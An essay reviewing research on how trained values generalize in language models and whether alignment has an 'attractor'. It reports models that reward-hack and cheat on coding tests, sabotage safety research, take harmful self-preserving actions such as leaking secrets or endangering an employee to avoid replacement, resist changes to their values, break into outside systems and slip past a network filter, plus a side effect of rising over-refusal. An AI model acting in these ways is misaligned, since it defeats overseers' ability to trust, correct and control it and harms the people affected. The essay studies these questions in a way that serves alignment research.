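Suppose a bank trains a model to tell mortgage customers about every fee, and afterwards the model also says more about the side effects of medicines. The training has spread, but the model may have become honest or may have picked up a habit of filling its answers with warnings. The bank could find out which by asking about a medicine with almost no side effects. An honest model would say it has almost none, while a model with the habit would give warnings anyway.

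### A bad habit in code

The best-known evidence that conduct can spread comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for help with code. Each was answered with code that contained a security hole, with no warning about it.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for its thoughts about AI, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It sometimes suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. A later article, *Training large language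 models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reported a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

The control experiments are the most informative. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but didn't misbehave broadly in other ways. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. An assistant that adds a vulnerability to a user's program without telling them is malicious or at least reckless, but one that provides the same code for a security class is helping to teach.

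Even training on lists of numbers can have this effect. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results without the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and did so more often when the format of a question was closer to that of the training data. The models trained on code also misbehaved more when they had to answer inside a Python template.

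It isn't obvious why training on bad code should make a model malicious in general. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a follow-up study cited in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, found that a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow data than a narrowly misaligned one. This may be because "act maliciously" is one change to the model, while "act maliciously when someone asks for code" is the same change plus a condition. Every example in the code dataset is a request for code, so learning the condition never improves a prediction. The general change is therefore easier to learn, provided that the model already has some notion of malice that training can strengthen.

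In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples, though such a model may still exist. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before fine-tuning, helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that much of the outcome depends on what the model was like before fine-tuning.

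The tendency for misbehaviour to spread beyond the domain of fine-tuning seems to come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had not yet been trained to be an assistant, so it can't be a side effect of safety training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) adds a more controlled test on toy networks. The share of misaligned data in pretraining made little difference to how widely an easy kind of misbehaviour spread later. For a harder kind, as that share grew, the change in other domains rose from about 20% to 37% of the change in the fine-tuned domain.

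These experiments are limited as evidence in the dispute about goals because, as Betley and colleagues point out, the misbehaviour is diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that recommends a hitman in one answer isn't working towards anything, and it may give a decent answer to the next question. The researchers also accept that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

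### From cheating to sabotage

In the code experiments, the researchers showed the model examples of bad conduct. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that bad conduct can spread in a similar way when a model learns during ordinary training that it earns reward. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), Anthropic used rewards to train models on coding tasks with loopholes, in the same sort of environments that it uses for its products. Models that learned reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a trick instead of doing the task, then behaved badly on unrelated tests. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, adds that the wider misbehaviour began at about the same point in training as the cheating and included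 attempts to sabotage safety research.

If this happened reliably it would be alarming, since developers can't find every loophole in advance. Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with models and tools that anyone can download. They gave two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS programming problems with three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model learned about the loopholes beforehand from roughly 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers.

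All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, even though it told them not to. After reading the invented documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the worst run with the documents alone, the misalignment rate averaged 12.8% across six tests, mostly because the model framed a colleague 65% of the time in one of them. The rate on each of the other tests was at most 5.5%. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, the largest GPT-OSS model was less misaligned than before. In two of the four models, reading the documents raised misalignment before any training by reward. Golechha and colleagues can't tell which difference from Anthropic's study explains the different results, because they have no access to Anthropic's models or training environments.

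Cheating can lead to worse behavior, but whether it does depends on the model and the training in ways nobody can yet predict.

### Training good conduct in one field

The OpenAI study looked for the same kind of spread in the opposite direction. Jagadeesh and colleagues listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and avoidance of unnecessary risk. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested each trait under pressure in fields from law to engineering, along with criteria for a good reply. In one conversation, a manager wants to install new software on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visiting VIP.

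They then trained two models by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing power. The baseline got the usual mix of tasks. The other got 95% of the usual mix and 5% of the new conversations, in which it earned reward for meeting the criteria. On 53 other tests of alignment and benefit, the second model did better than the baseline on 44, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three of the losses.

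Since the conversations covered twelve fields, some of them overlapped with the tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model with only health conversations in the 5%. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average, and did significantly worse on one.

| Test (1 is the best score) | Baseline | Health conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
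| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference in the table could easily be chance, but the one in the top row is harder to dismiss as chance. The coding tasks have no honest solution, so a model must have cheated if its program passes the checks. The model trained to behave well on questions about medicines and symptoms cheated much less, though it still cheated a good deal.

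Jagadeesh and colleagues tested some of the other possible explanations for these gains. They gave a model the conversations from all twelve fields but rewarded it for general helpfulness. It did not do significantly better than the baseline on the ten tests they ran, so the subject matter alone can't account for the gains. The model trained on good conduct also refused more requests, 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chat. This is a real drawback, but when the researchers compared only the cases in which neither model refused, the model trained on good conduct still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

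A model might also behave well because it recognizes a test. To check this, the researchers looked at the 16 tests they had built from real users' conversations. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. They don't claim to have ruled this explanation out, and the smaller gain is a reason to keep it in mind.

This study is only partial evidence that the intended value spread. As with human ratings, the model might have learned only what its graders approve of, and many of the tests wouldn't reveal this because a grader scores them too. The impossible coding tasks provide some evidence against this, since a model that had learned only to pass the checks would cheat, and this model cheated less. But a model that had learned what evaluators disapprove of would also cheat less on tasks that looked like evaluations.

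#### How firmly the good conduct held

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by telling each model to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while that of the model trained on the full set of conversations fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so the training hadn't made the model less responsive to instructions in general.

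In a harsher experiment, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and then tested them for general misalignment, the kind of spread that Betley and colleagues found. The comparison model's score fell by 0.36, while the score of the model trained on good conduct fell by 0.08. That model still learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread less beyond medicine. The comparison model was taken from before any reinforcement learning, so a large amount of training on ordinary tasks might have had the same protective effect.

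### One switch or many

One interpretation of these results is that a language model acquires a general notion of good and bad conduct from human text, and that later training mostly switches it from one to the other. Marks and colleagues propose a version of this, in which training selects a character from the many a model has learned to simulate. If they are right, a model trained on bad code learns from it what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, and the rest of its behavior follows from that character.

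Wang and colleagues, whose work Betley and colleagues review, found a feature inside fine-tuned models that they called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. They also reported that training on a small number of harmless examples, even from a different narrow field, undid much of the damage, as we would expect if the original training had mainly strengthened an existing feature rather than changed the whole model.

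Researchers have also found that telling a model to misbehave during training makes it less likely to misbehave later, without the instruction. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that Anthropic used a technique like this to limit the damage from reward hacking. This fits the reading, since cheating on request doesn't suggest a bad character the way cheating against orders does. The same thing happened when the insecure code was requested for a security class.

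But the details don't fit a single mechanism for misalignment. Researchers can summarize what fine-tuning does to a model's internal numbers as a direction, and compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues compared models that had become misaligned after training on different datasets and found similarities mostly above 0.8, which looked like strong evidence of one shared direction for misalignment.

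*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) repeats the comparison with more kinds of data. The directions from advice and chat datasets again resembled one another, but their similarity to the directions from code datasets was low and sometimes negative. The paper also includes a direct test on one model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice. Removing this model's own misalignment direction improved its behavior, but removing the direction found by training the same starting model on insecure code made its behavior worse. If both kinds of training had caused the same internal change, removing either direction should have improved the model's behavior.

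Other researchers doubt that the effect is stable at all. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this result depended partly on surface features of the data, such as the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out these features without changing the meaning of the data, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The models' internal representations also drifted back and forth during training, whether alignment was improving or worsening, which makes it hard to identify a lasting change of character.

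Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many tests of alignment to see whether a model that does well on one also does well on others. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models identically. The correlation is weak but higher than chance would produce, so the tests have a little in common.

I would infer at most that a model has several loosely connected dispositions, some of which training tends to move together. A developer who checks the model in conversation may therefore learn little about what it does when it writes code. If one disposition controlled all its behavior, good conduct in medical conversations would be a decent sign of good conduct everywhere.

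### The same lessons, different values

The experiments so far mainly show that conduct spreads. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tests which value spreads. Its first experiment was about cheese.

The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on chats in which the assistant expressed opinions about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These opinions are consistent with a taste for cheap and accessible things, a fondness for American things, or no wider values at all. The chats don't favour any one of these explanations, just as CoinRun's training levels didn't separate the coin from the end of the level.

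Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, then fine-tuned both on identical chats about cheese preferences. Each set of documents described a "model spec", a statement of how the model should behave and why. One spec explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. After the fine-tuning, the first copy consistently preferred the more affordable option in fields such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents without the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

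This is the clearest case of the same demonstrations producing different values. The trainers could not have predicted from the cheese chats alone which values the model would learn. But they also got the value they wanted, because they had explained the reason for the behaviour before demonstrating it.

Li and colleagues then tested the method in a more serious scenario, in which a model managed a company's email and discovered that the company might replace it. The model could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained no such scenarios, only short conversations in which the assistant followed the spec. The spec discussed why fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

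| How often the model took harmful actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Reading about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

In some comparisons, models trained on texts about the spec before fine-tuning also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same result. With very large amounts of data that included written reasoning, however, one of the models did equally well without those texts. Both methods brought harmful actions so close to zero that the test could no longer show a difference between them.

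Models that learned a spec of five bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% when the spec broke them into many more specific rules, and 2% when it instead explained the values behind them. Carlsmith worries that capable systems will satisfy their restraints on a technicality, and here explanations seem to have helped a model apply a rule as intended. But these models weren't very good at searching for technicalities, so the result doesn't show what a much more capable model would find.

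### Where earlier reading made little difference

An OpenAI team had already tried a related idea on a larger scale, and it mostly failed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described experiments on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens (word fragments), in which fictional AIs faced temptations and behaved well. They trained a second on the same amount of text about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three at length on mathematics, code and reasoning, but left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

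As expected, the model trained on documents about good AIs gave the best answers to multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, and the model trained on documents about bad AIs gave the worst. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety.

The pattern did not hold in conversation. The model trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs scored about the same on all but two of the tests. The first behaved better on a test of whether a model would blackmail somebody to avoid being replaced, and the second behaved better on the other. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three averages weren't significantly different.

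OpenAI suggests that reading about misaligned AI, however the story ends, may make the subject more prominent for a model and help it learn good habits later. But the researchers say they have no good explanation for the reversal. They add that 340 million tokens may be too few and that they tried only one kind of document.

This result seems to contradict Li and colleagues', but the two experiments used different documents and different later training. Li and colleagues used documents that stated principles and reasons for the model itself, then trained it on demonstrations of good conduct. OpenAI used stories about other AIs, then trained the model on problems in mathematics and code. If the documents mainly affect how a model interprets ambiguous demonstrations, they should matter much less when they are followed by long training on mathematics and code instead. This explanation is a guess,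 but it would be easy to test by swapping the documents between the two experiments.

Li and colleagues share one of OpenAI's concerns. They used much less later training, and they say their method might not keep its advantage through the heavy reasoning training that leading models now get.

### The value or the style

Chats about cheese leave open which of two values a model will learn. A more ordinary danger is that a model learns a surface feature that happened to accompany a value instead of the value itself. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this.

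In one example, a user of a healthcare assistant always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options. All of those doctors happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that learned the user's real preference would recommend doctors in any specialty who explain things well, while one that learned the coincidental pattern would recommend family doctors.

The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. It pairs a value, such as avoiding harm or treating people fairly, with a trivial preference, such as one for formal or informal language, and then breaks the pairing.

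| | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal (the user always picks this) | Fair, informal |
| Test | Avoids harm, informal | Fair, formal |

After seeing several of the examples, the model has to predict which test option the user would pick. It picks the option that avoids harm if it goes by the value, and the formal one if it goes by the style.

Across nine models and more than 100,000 predictions, the models followed the deeper value rather than surface features 30% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Every model scored below chance, and giving the models 40 examples instead of 5 made no difference. In three of five comparisons, the larger version of a model did slightly worse than the smaller one. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the rate to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they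 kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning. Among the values tested, only tradition reached 51%.

These scores are poor, but the examples fit both explanations perfectly, so a model that goes by the style hasn't strictly made a mistake. Human volunteers in the researchers' checks could reliably tell which option matched which value, but they had been given the user's values in advance, so the checks don't show how people would do in the models' position. The models also did well when told which values were involved, so their weakness is in working out the value from the choices. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old by now, and none is newer than GPT-4.1.

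More importantly for this dispute, the benchmark tests how well a model predicts someone else's values. A model that guesses wrongly what a user cares about lacks a capability, whatever its own goals are. The examples were also given in the prompt, so the models weren't trained on them. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that the result still shows what today's models tend to infer from ambiguous evidence. If the same tendency affects what a model learns in training, trainers who want to teach a value should worry about whatever else accompanies it in the training data. The obvious next step is to fine-tune models on such examples and see how the models themselves behave, but Ashkinaze and colleagues leave that to later work.

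### Agents that went beyond their limits

In 2026 developers also saw capable agents act outside their authorized scope, though not in planned experiments on values. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had slipped past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July attack and thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. That fits agents with the wrong goal, which wanted the score and never cared about their limits. It fits equally well with agents that cared about their limits but cared more about finishing the task, like the system whose aversion worth 5 was outweighed by a project worth 100. Or the agents may have misunderstood what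 they had permission to do. Reports of high-stakes incidents can't separate the first two possibilities, so researchers would have to vary what an agent stands to gain. An agent with a weak aversion should stay within its limits when crossing them brings little, while one with no aversion would cross them for almost nothing, at least if it expected no penalty.

### What each side can claim

People who expect values to generalize well can fairly claim that trained behavior spreads beyond the situations it was trained in. Training on conversations about health made a model cheat less at programming, even though those conversations were only 5% of the training mix, so it would be odd to call alignment brittle in general. They can also point out that the values that spread have been recognizable to people. When GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code, it started talking like a villain in a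 story, which is what we would expect if training selects among concepts that a model has already learned from human text. This fits Carlsmith's suggestion that motives will tend to form around such concepts, and the rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are weak evidence that the tendency grows with capability.

Soares and Yudkowsky can argue that the spread of values helps only if the right values spread. Malice spread beyond a coding exercise by the same mechanism that spread care beyond a medical one. The outcome sometimes depended on a detail that a trainer could easily overlook, such as whether the user had asked for the insecure code. The cheese experiment comes close to illustrating Soares's free parameter, because identical lessons led to different values and something outside the lessons determined which. Betley and colleagues also admit that their first result surprised even researchers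 in the field, which gives little reason to trust that anyone will foresee the next one.

These experiments give neither side much evidence about the sharp left turn itself. The models don't redesign their own ways of thinking or pursue projects over months, and most of the tests looked at a model's answer to a question or short task. The coding tasks are a somewhat harder test than the moral questions that Soares discounts, because they give the model an incentive to act badly rather than to say something bad, but the stakes are still very low.

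An experiment that both sides might accept would combine the two best designs. Researchers could pick two values that favour the same choices throughout training, as affordability and patriotism do with cheese, and try to instil one of them in a series of increasingly capable models. They could then offer each model a choice where the two values conflict, and increase what it would gain by following the unintended one. Soares's position would be harder to hold if more capable models followed the intended value more often, and kept following it as the stakes rose. The optimists' position would be harder to hold if more capable models needed increasingly careful preparation to acquire the intended value, or abandoned it at lower stakes.

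## Pressures that might keep goals on target as a system keeps learning

The models in those experiments were tested after they had stopped learning. Soares's prediction concerns systems that keep learning, whose goals might shift in ways nobody trained for. In his view, capabilities have an attractor, but "there's no analogous alignment well to slide into". Several people have replied by proposing an attractor for alignment. An attractor in his sense has to undo small errors, so each proposal should explain what would happen to a system whose goal was slightly wrong. It also matters whether the correction would come from outside the system or only from goals it already has.

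### Willingness to accept correction

Corrigibility is the best-known candidate. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that it has a broad "basin of attraction". Suppose an AI assistant manages a doctor's appointments and wrongly believes she wants them all kept to ten minutes. A corrigible assistant knows she wants it to understand her preferences correctly, even though it doesn't yet know what they are. So it tells her what it has assumed, accepts her correction and passes the corrected version on to any successor it helps to build. An assistant that cared about short appointments for their own sake would see her correction as a threat to them, and its error would persist. Christiano compares building a corrigible system to walking along the bottom of a ravine, and building the other kind to walking along a balance beam.

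He thinks a system can get into the basin without knowing much about human values. It only has to predict things like "a person who presses the off switch wants the machine to stop", and it will get better at such predictions as it becomes more capable.

One commenter compares the basin to a space probe that people can reach only by radio. As long as the probe's software listens for new instructions, controllers on the ground can correct almost anything else on board, including the programming language it accepts. Uploading a clumsy language by mistake would make the next repair harder, but uploading software that ignores the radio would make any later repair impossible.

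Max Harms bases his plan, Corrigibility as a Singular Target, on this idea. The AI's only goal would be to empower its principal (the person it works for) to understand and correct it. Other approaches make corrigibility a restriction on some further goal, such as improving the world, which then gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown. Harms describes the basin as a hope that an AI close to corrigibility will cooperate with people who are fixing it. He considers the plan close to necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the plan with benchmarks or training runs.

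Some goals that sound very close to corrigibility seem to lie outside the basin. Harms considers an AI that wants to acquire its principal's desires. It might save a record of the principal's brain and then wipe out humanity, so that nobody could switch it off before it had finished learning them. He also considers an AI that wants its principal to get what they want. It might manipulate the principal into wanting something easy to supply, such as paperclips. Neither AI would regard itself as faulty, so neither would ask to be repaired.

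#### Repairs that run out

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes the most detailed case against relying on the basin. Its author accepts that a roughly corrigible AI would help engineers fix the flaws they can see, but expects the process to stall after that.

The essay's analogy is a cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They will soon find the leaks and the drag, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no lake produces waves like that. If they fix only what goes wrong on the lake, they will lose the ship, so they need to work out how much stress the ocean could put on the hull and make it strong enough to withstand that.

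Test results could make an AI's goals look less flawed than they are. Suppose an AI has 40 flaws in its goals. Tests can reveal 30 of them, and the other 10 appear only after it has spent months improving itself. If engineers fix half of the remaining visible flaws in each round, about one is left after five rounds. Tests would then find about one flaw, although about 11 remain.

A corrigible AI may have trouble reporting the other ten, because it has to guess, as the engineers do, how it will behave in conditions it hasn't met. In one of the essay's examples, a person behaves well by imagining what an overseer would say. If the person gets cleverer and the imagined overseer doesn't, the person eventually wins every argument with it. An AI with the same arrangement could honestly report that it always consults its overseer, even if it also wins every argument.

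Engineers could instead move through the dangerous changes slowly, retraining as they go. But the essay argues that an AI better than people at research could plausibly recognize a test of corrigibility and pass it. Retraining might also hide a problem without removing its cause, and the engineers would then lose their evidence of it.

The author concludes that this route to advanced AI is "near guaranteed to fail", which is a much stronger claim than the argument supports. The author reached it by imagining possible designs for a mind and listing the flaws that testing would miss, and admits that a creative person can overestimate the danger this way. Nobody can yet calculate how a year of research affects an AI's goals. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but also a reason to doubt a prediction of near-certain failure.

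Another critic tells a story in which an AI loses its corrigibility despite having no flaw at the start. The AI helps its supervisor and also comes to care about one of the supervisor's friends. It decides to always help the supervisor unless the supervisor tries to hurt the friend. It expects the exception never to matter, but by making it, the AI has stopped being corrigible. The critic concedes that this is a made-up story about a humanlike machine, but says the argument for a basin of corrigibility seems to be one too.

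Harms thinks that selecting for competence also selects for habits such as tracking scarce resources and bottlenecks. Training an AI to think only about its immediate task works against those habits, so he expects such training to fail if developers put too much weight on competence. He understands Soares to mean something like this by calling corrigibility "anti-natural".

Even a system that stayed corrigible might need more than its supervisor's instructions. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that a strongly corrigible AI has to work out human values except in a few simple cases, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and longer-term. For example, an AI explaining a policy to a minister has to choose which facts to put first. That choice may change what she wants, and an instruction not to manipulate her doesn't specify which order is fair.

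Soares's more general reply to proposals of this kind is that a wide target doesn't ensure that a system is pointed at it. Even if the basin is as broad as Christiano hopes, training could still put a system outside it, where nothing would draw it in.

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* asks whether values might have such a basin. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* answers yes for anything that somebody designed. The essay argues that evolved creatures serve their own ends, but a constructed agent ought to do what its makers want, so misalignment is a design flaw that somebody should correct. This gives engineers a clear standard, but it gives the AI a reason to change only if the AI already cares about meeting that standard. The washing-machine system that wanted high marks could agree that it was defective by the company's standard and keep typing in marks.

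### Values that have to agree with one another

A commenter who replied to Soares accepts that corrigibility will generalize very badly, but expects a system's particular values to generalize moderately well and its way of weighing them against one another very well. The commenter suspects that this "meta ethics attractor" is stronger than the attractor for capabilities.

The argument is that different parts of a network trained by reward might specialize in different situations, each acquiring values suited to its own. The network has no clear boundaries between agents, so it is a little like a committee. To act coherently, the parts have to find a policy they can all accept. They might test a proposed policy by looking for cases where it badly violates one part's values, then revise it. Moral philosophers test theories against counterexamples in much the same way, so a very different mind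 might come to reason about ethics much as people do. The commenter acknowledges that this step sounds like a stretch.

Conflicts among a system's own values push it toward a compromise, but the compromise depends on the values and their weights. For example, two medical assistants might both value patients' health and approval, and both settle conflicts by adding up weighted scores, yet reach different compromises because their weights differ.

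| Reply to a worrying symptom | Health | Approval | Total if health counts 3 and approval 1 | Total if health counts 1 and approval 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the bad news | 2 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Reassure the patient | −1 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

Both assistants reflect in the same way but reach opposite conclusions. If the weights are only slightly off, most decisions come out the same, but nothing in the procedure corrects the weights. Reflection might change weights as well as apply them, and minds with fairly similar starting values might tend to converge. The commenter gives no particular reason to think so, and would still have to explain why they converge on what the developers intended.

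### Power for other people

Another commenter says that Soares has missed a known attractor, empowerment. In the research literature, a being's empowerment is roughly its ability to affect its own future. The usual formula is

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

where A is the action, S′ is the situation that follows, I is the information one carries about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing A. If actions have certain results, this is the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of situations the being can reach. Someone who can get to eight different places in the next hour has 3 bits, and someone in a locked room has none.

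Money, health and knowledge empower people regardless of what they want. An AI that tried to empower people could therefore help them without working out everything they value, and a small misunderstanding of their tastes would do little harm. This is an advantage over a goal that lists human values one by one.

But whatever makes power an attractor applies to any agent, including the AI. The commenter concedes that selfish empowerment is plausibly a stronger attractor than the altruistic kind, which is close to what Soares means by instrumental goals. An agent benefits from keeping its own options open, but nothing comparable makes it care about keeping other people's open, so its makers would have to build in that concern.

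Critics of the proposal add that people don't only want power. A woman who saves for a year to see a famous river spends money on the trip that could have bought many other things. An AI that maximized her empowerment would rather she kept saving. Defenders try to explain pleasures like a river view, or the wish for status, as products of a drive toward empowerment, but the critics think some of these desires are built in.

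The same commenter argues more convincingly that an AI's goal can become more accurate as its model of the world improves, because the goal has to refer to things in that model, such as people. Another participant asked whether this gives any assurance that the goal will be the right one. The commenter answered that it doesn't quite, because somebody first needs a reliable procedure for finding the intended concept in the model, and that is the core of the alignment problem. Learning may therefore keep a goal attached to the right concept, but only after that procedure has attached it.

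### Goals that serve other goals

Soares treats instrumental goals as a threat to whatever restraints an AI has. Wentworth and Lorell proposed in 2025 that they are a friendlier kind of goal than people assume. Their example is someone baking a cake who goes out for cocoa powder. The trip serves the cake, so it comes with unstated restrictions. The shopper won't smash the eggs on the way out or leave the oven to melt, because either would spoil the cake. If the trip starts to harm the larger plan, the shopper abandons it.

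This is much like corrigibility, and the pressure toward it comes from the plan above. Harms agrees that a capable agent will want its own parts to be corrigible in this sense, since a search for money is useless if it defeats the purpose of having the money. He disagrees about how far this corrigibility extends. For example, chefs who share a kitchen keep out of one another's way because they all want the restaurant to succeed, but they might happily cheat a taxi driver in another city.

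Wentworth and Lorell also suggest a bolder version, in which developers leave out final goals and build an agent that pursues only subgoals useful for nearly anything. It would respect other agents' plans as the shopper respects the eggs. Harms predicts that such an agent would be fairly easy to make and would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for nearly anything. He sees no reason for the agent to care about anyone else's purposes or, for example, to let him spend money it holds.

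His objection seems right for now. A subgoal is safe because the goal it serves restricts it, and someone still has to choose that goal. Training may also blur the difference between subgoals and final goals. Suppose a kitchen robot earns 5 points for a cake and 1 for each packet of cocoa it fetches, because its trainers noticed that cocoa usually leads to cake. A robot that fetches 20 packets and bakes nothing earns 20 points, while one that fetches a single packet and bakes a cake earns 6. The first has learned to pursue cocoa as an end in itself, without the restrictions that made fetching it for a cake safe.

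### Preferences that grow more alike

These proposals are all arguments, but one group claims to have measured values converging. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), gave language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then fitted numbers to the answers. In their model each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the chance of preferring x to y is

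P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a given point. If x has average 1, y has average 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

The more capable a model was, the better a single set of utilities explained its choices. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another. This convergence looks like an attractor, but not one the developers intended. For example, the fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, which is the opposite of what Christiano's basin requires.

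Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data causes the convergence. If so, the pressure acts during training and would stop once a system began learning mainly from its own experience. Their method forces a choice between two short sentences, so it produces a number even for a model that would decline to rank lives in conversation. Consistent answers also don't show that the model is working toward a goal. Still, the finding counts against the hope that scale alone will align models' values, because the values that became more alike included some that nobody would have chosen.

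### Byrnes on supervision

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. A good motive can guide a system well when people check each step and give feedback on each new discovery. The same motive comes under much more strain when the system learns by itself and keeps creating options that nobody had considered. Byrnes examines three reasons for optimism and doubts each of them.

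**People may stay involved.** If a chemist and an AI discover a new class of compounds together, the chemist can decide which ones she is willing to see made, so her preferences keep up with the discoveries. Byrnes thinks many optimists have this picture in mind because it is how people use AI today. He is glad people use AI this way, but he doesn't expect it to last, because people supply judgement that current systems lack, and developers will eventually build systems that don't need their help. He finds it plausible that AI tools will make alignment researchers 50% more productive. He objects to plans that count on a tenfold gain, or on AI replacing the researchers, because he thinks these would require the autonomous systems that the research is supposed to make safe.

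**Good motives may survive.** An AI might use all its inventiveness on the problem it was given, such as designing a protein or choosing a site for a solar-cell factory, and none on rethinking what it wants. Byrnes asks how anyone would make sure of that. People who used to climb hills for the view can now get something similar from a video game, and an AI might also find strange new ways to satisfy its drives. Soares argues that a system capable of original research must examine its own thinking, and that this leads it to reinterpret its goals. Byrnes is unsure about this. He thinks the step is neither safe by default nor doomed to fail, and he would want to know how the system had learned to work alone.

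He also doubts that obedient problem-solvers would be enough. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses, often with government funding, at a risk he considers far out of proportion to the benefit. An AI that follows its users' wishes will help them do this research. To talk them out of it, an AI would have to rely on its own judgement, which can't come from the preferences that led to the research. This is a problem for Millidge's argument in particular, because a system that has learned human preferences perfectly will have learned the bad ones too.

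**Developers may do better than Ev.** Ev, Byrnes's imaginary designer of humans, had no way to make genetic fitness an explicit goal. Developers might find the concept they intend inside an AI and make the AI want it. Byrnes says only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". He worries that the goal would have to last through endless changes in the system's ideas and options, including those it reached by thinking about itself, without anyone correcting it. There is no precedent for that. Ev never fixed a learned concept as a permanent goal, so her experience is poor evidence for or against the plan.

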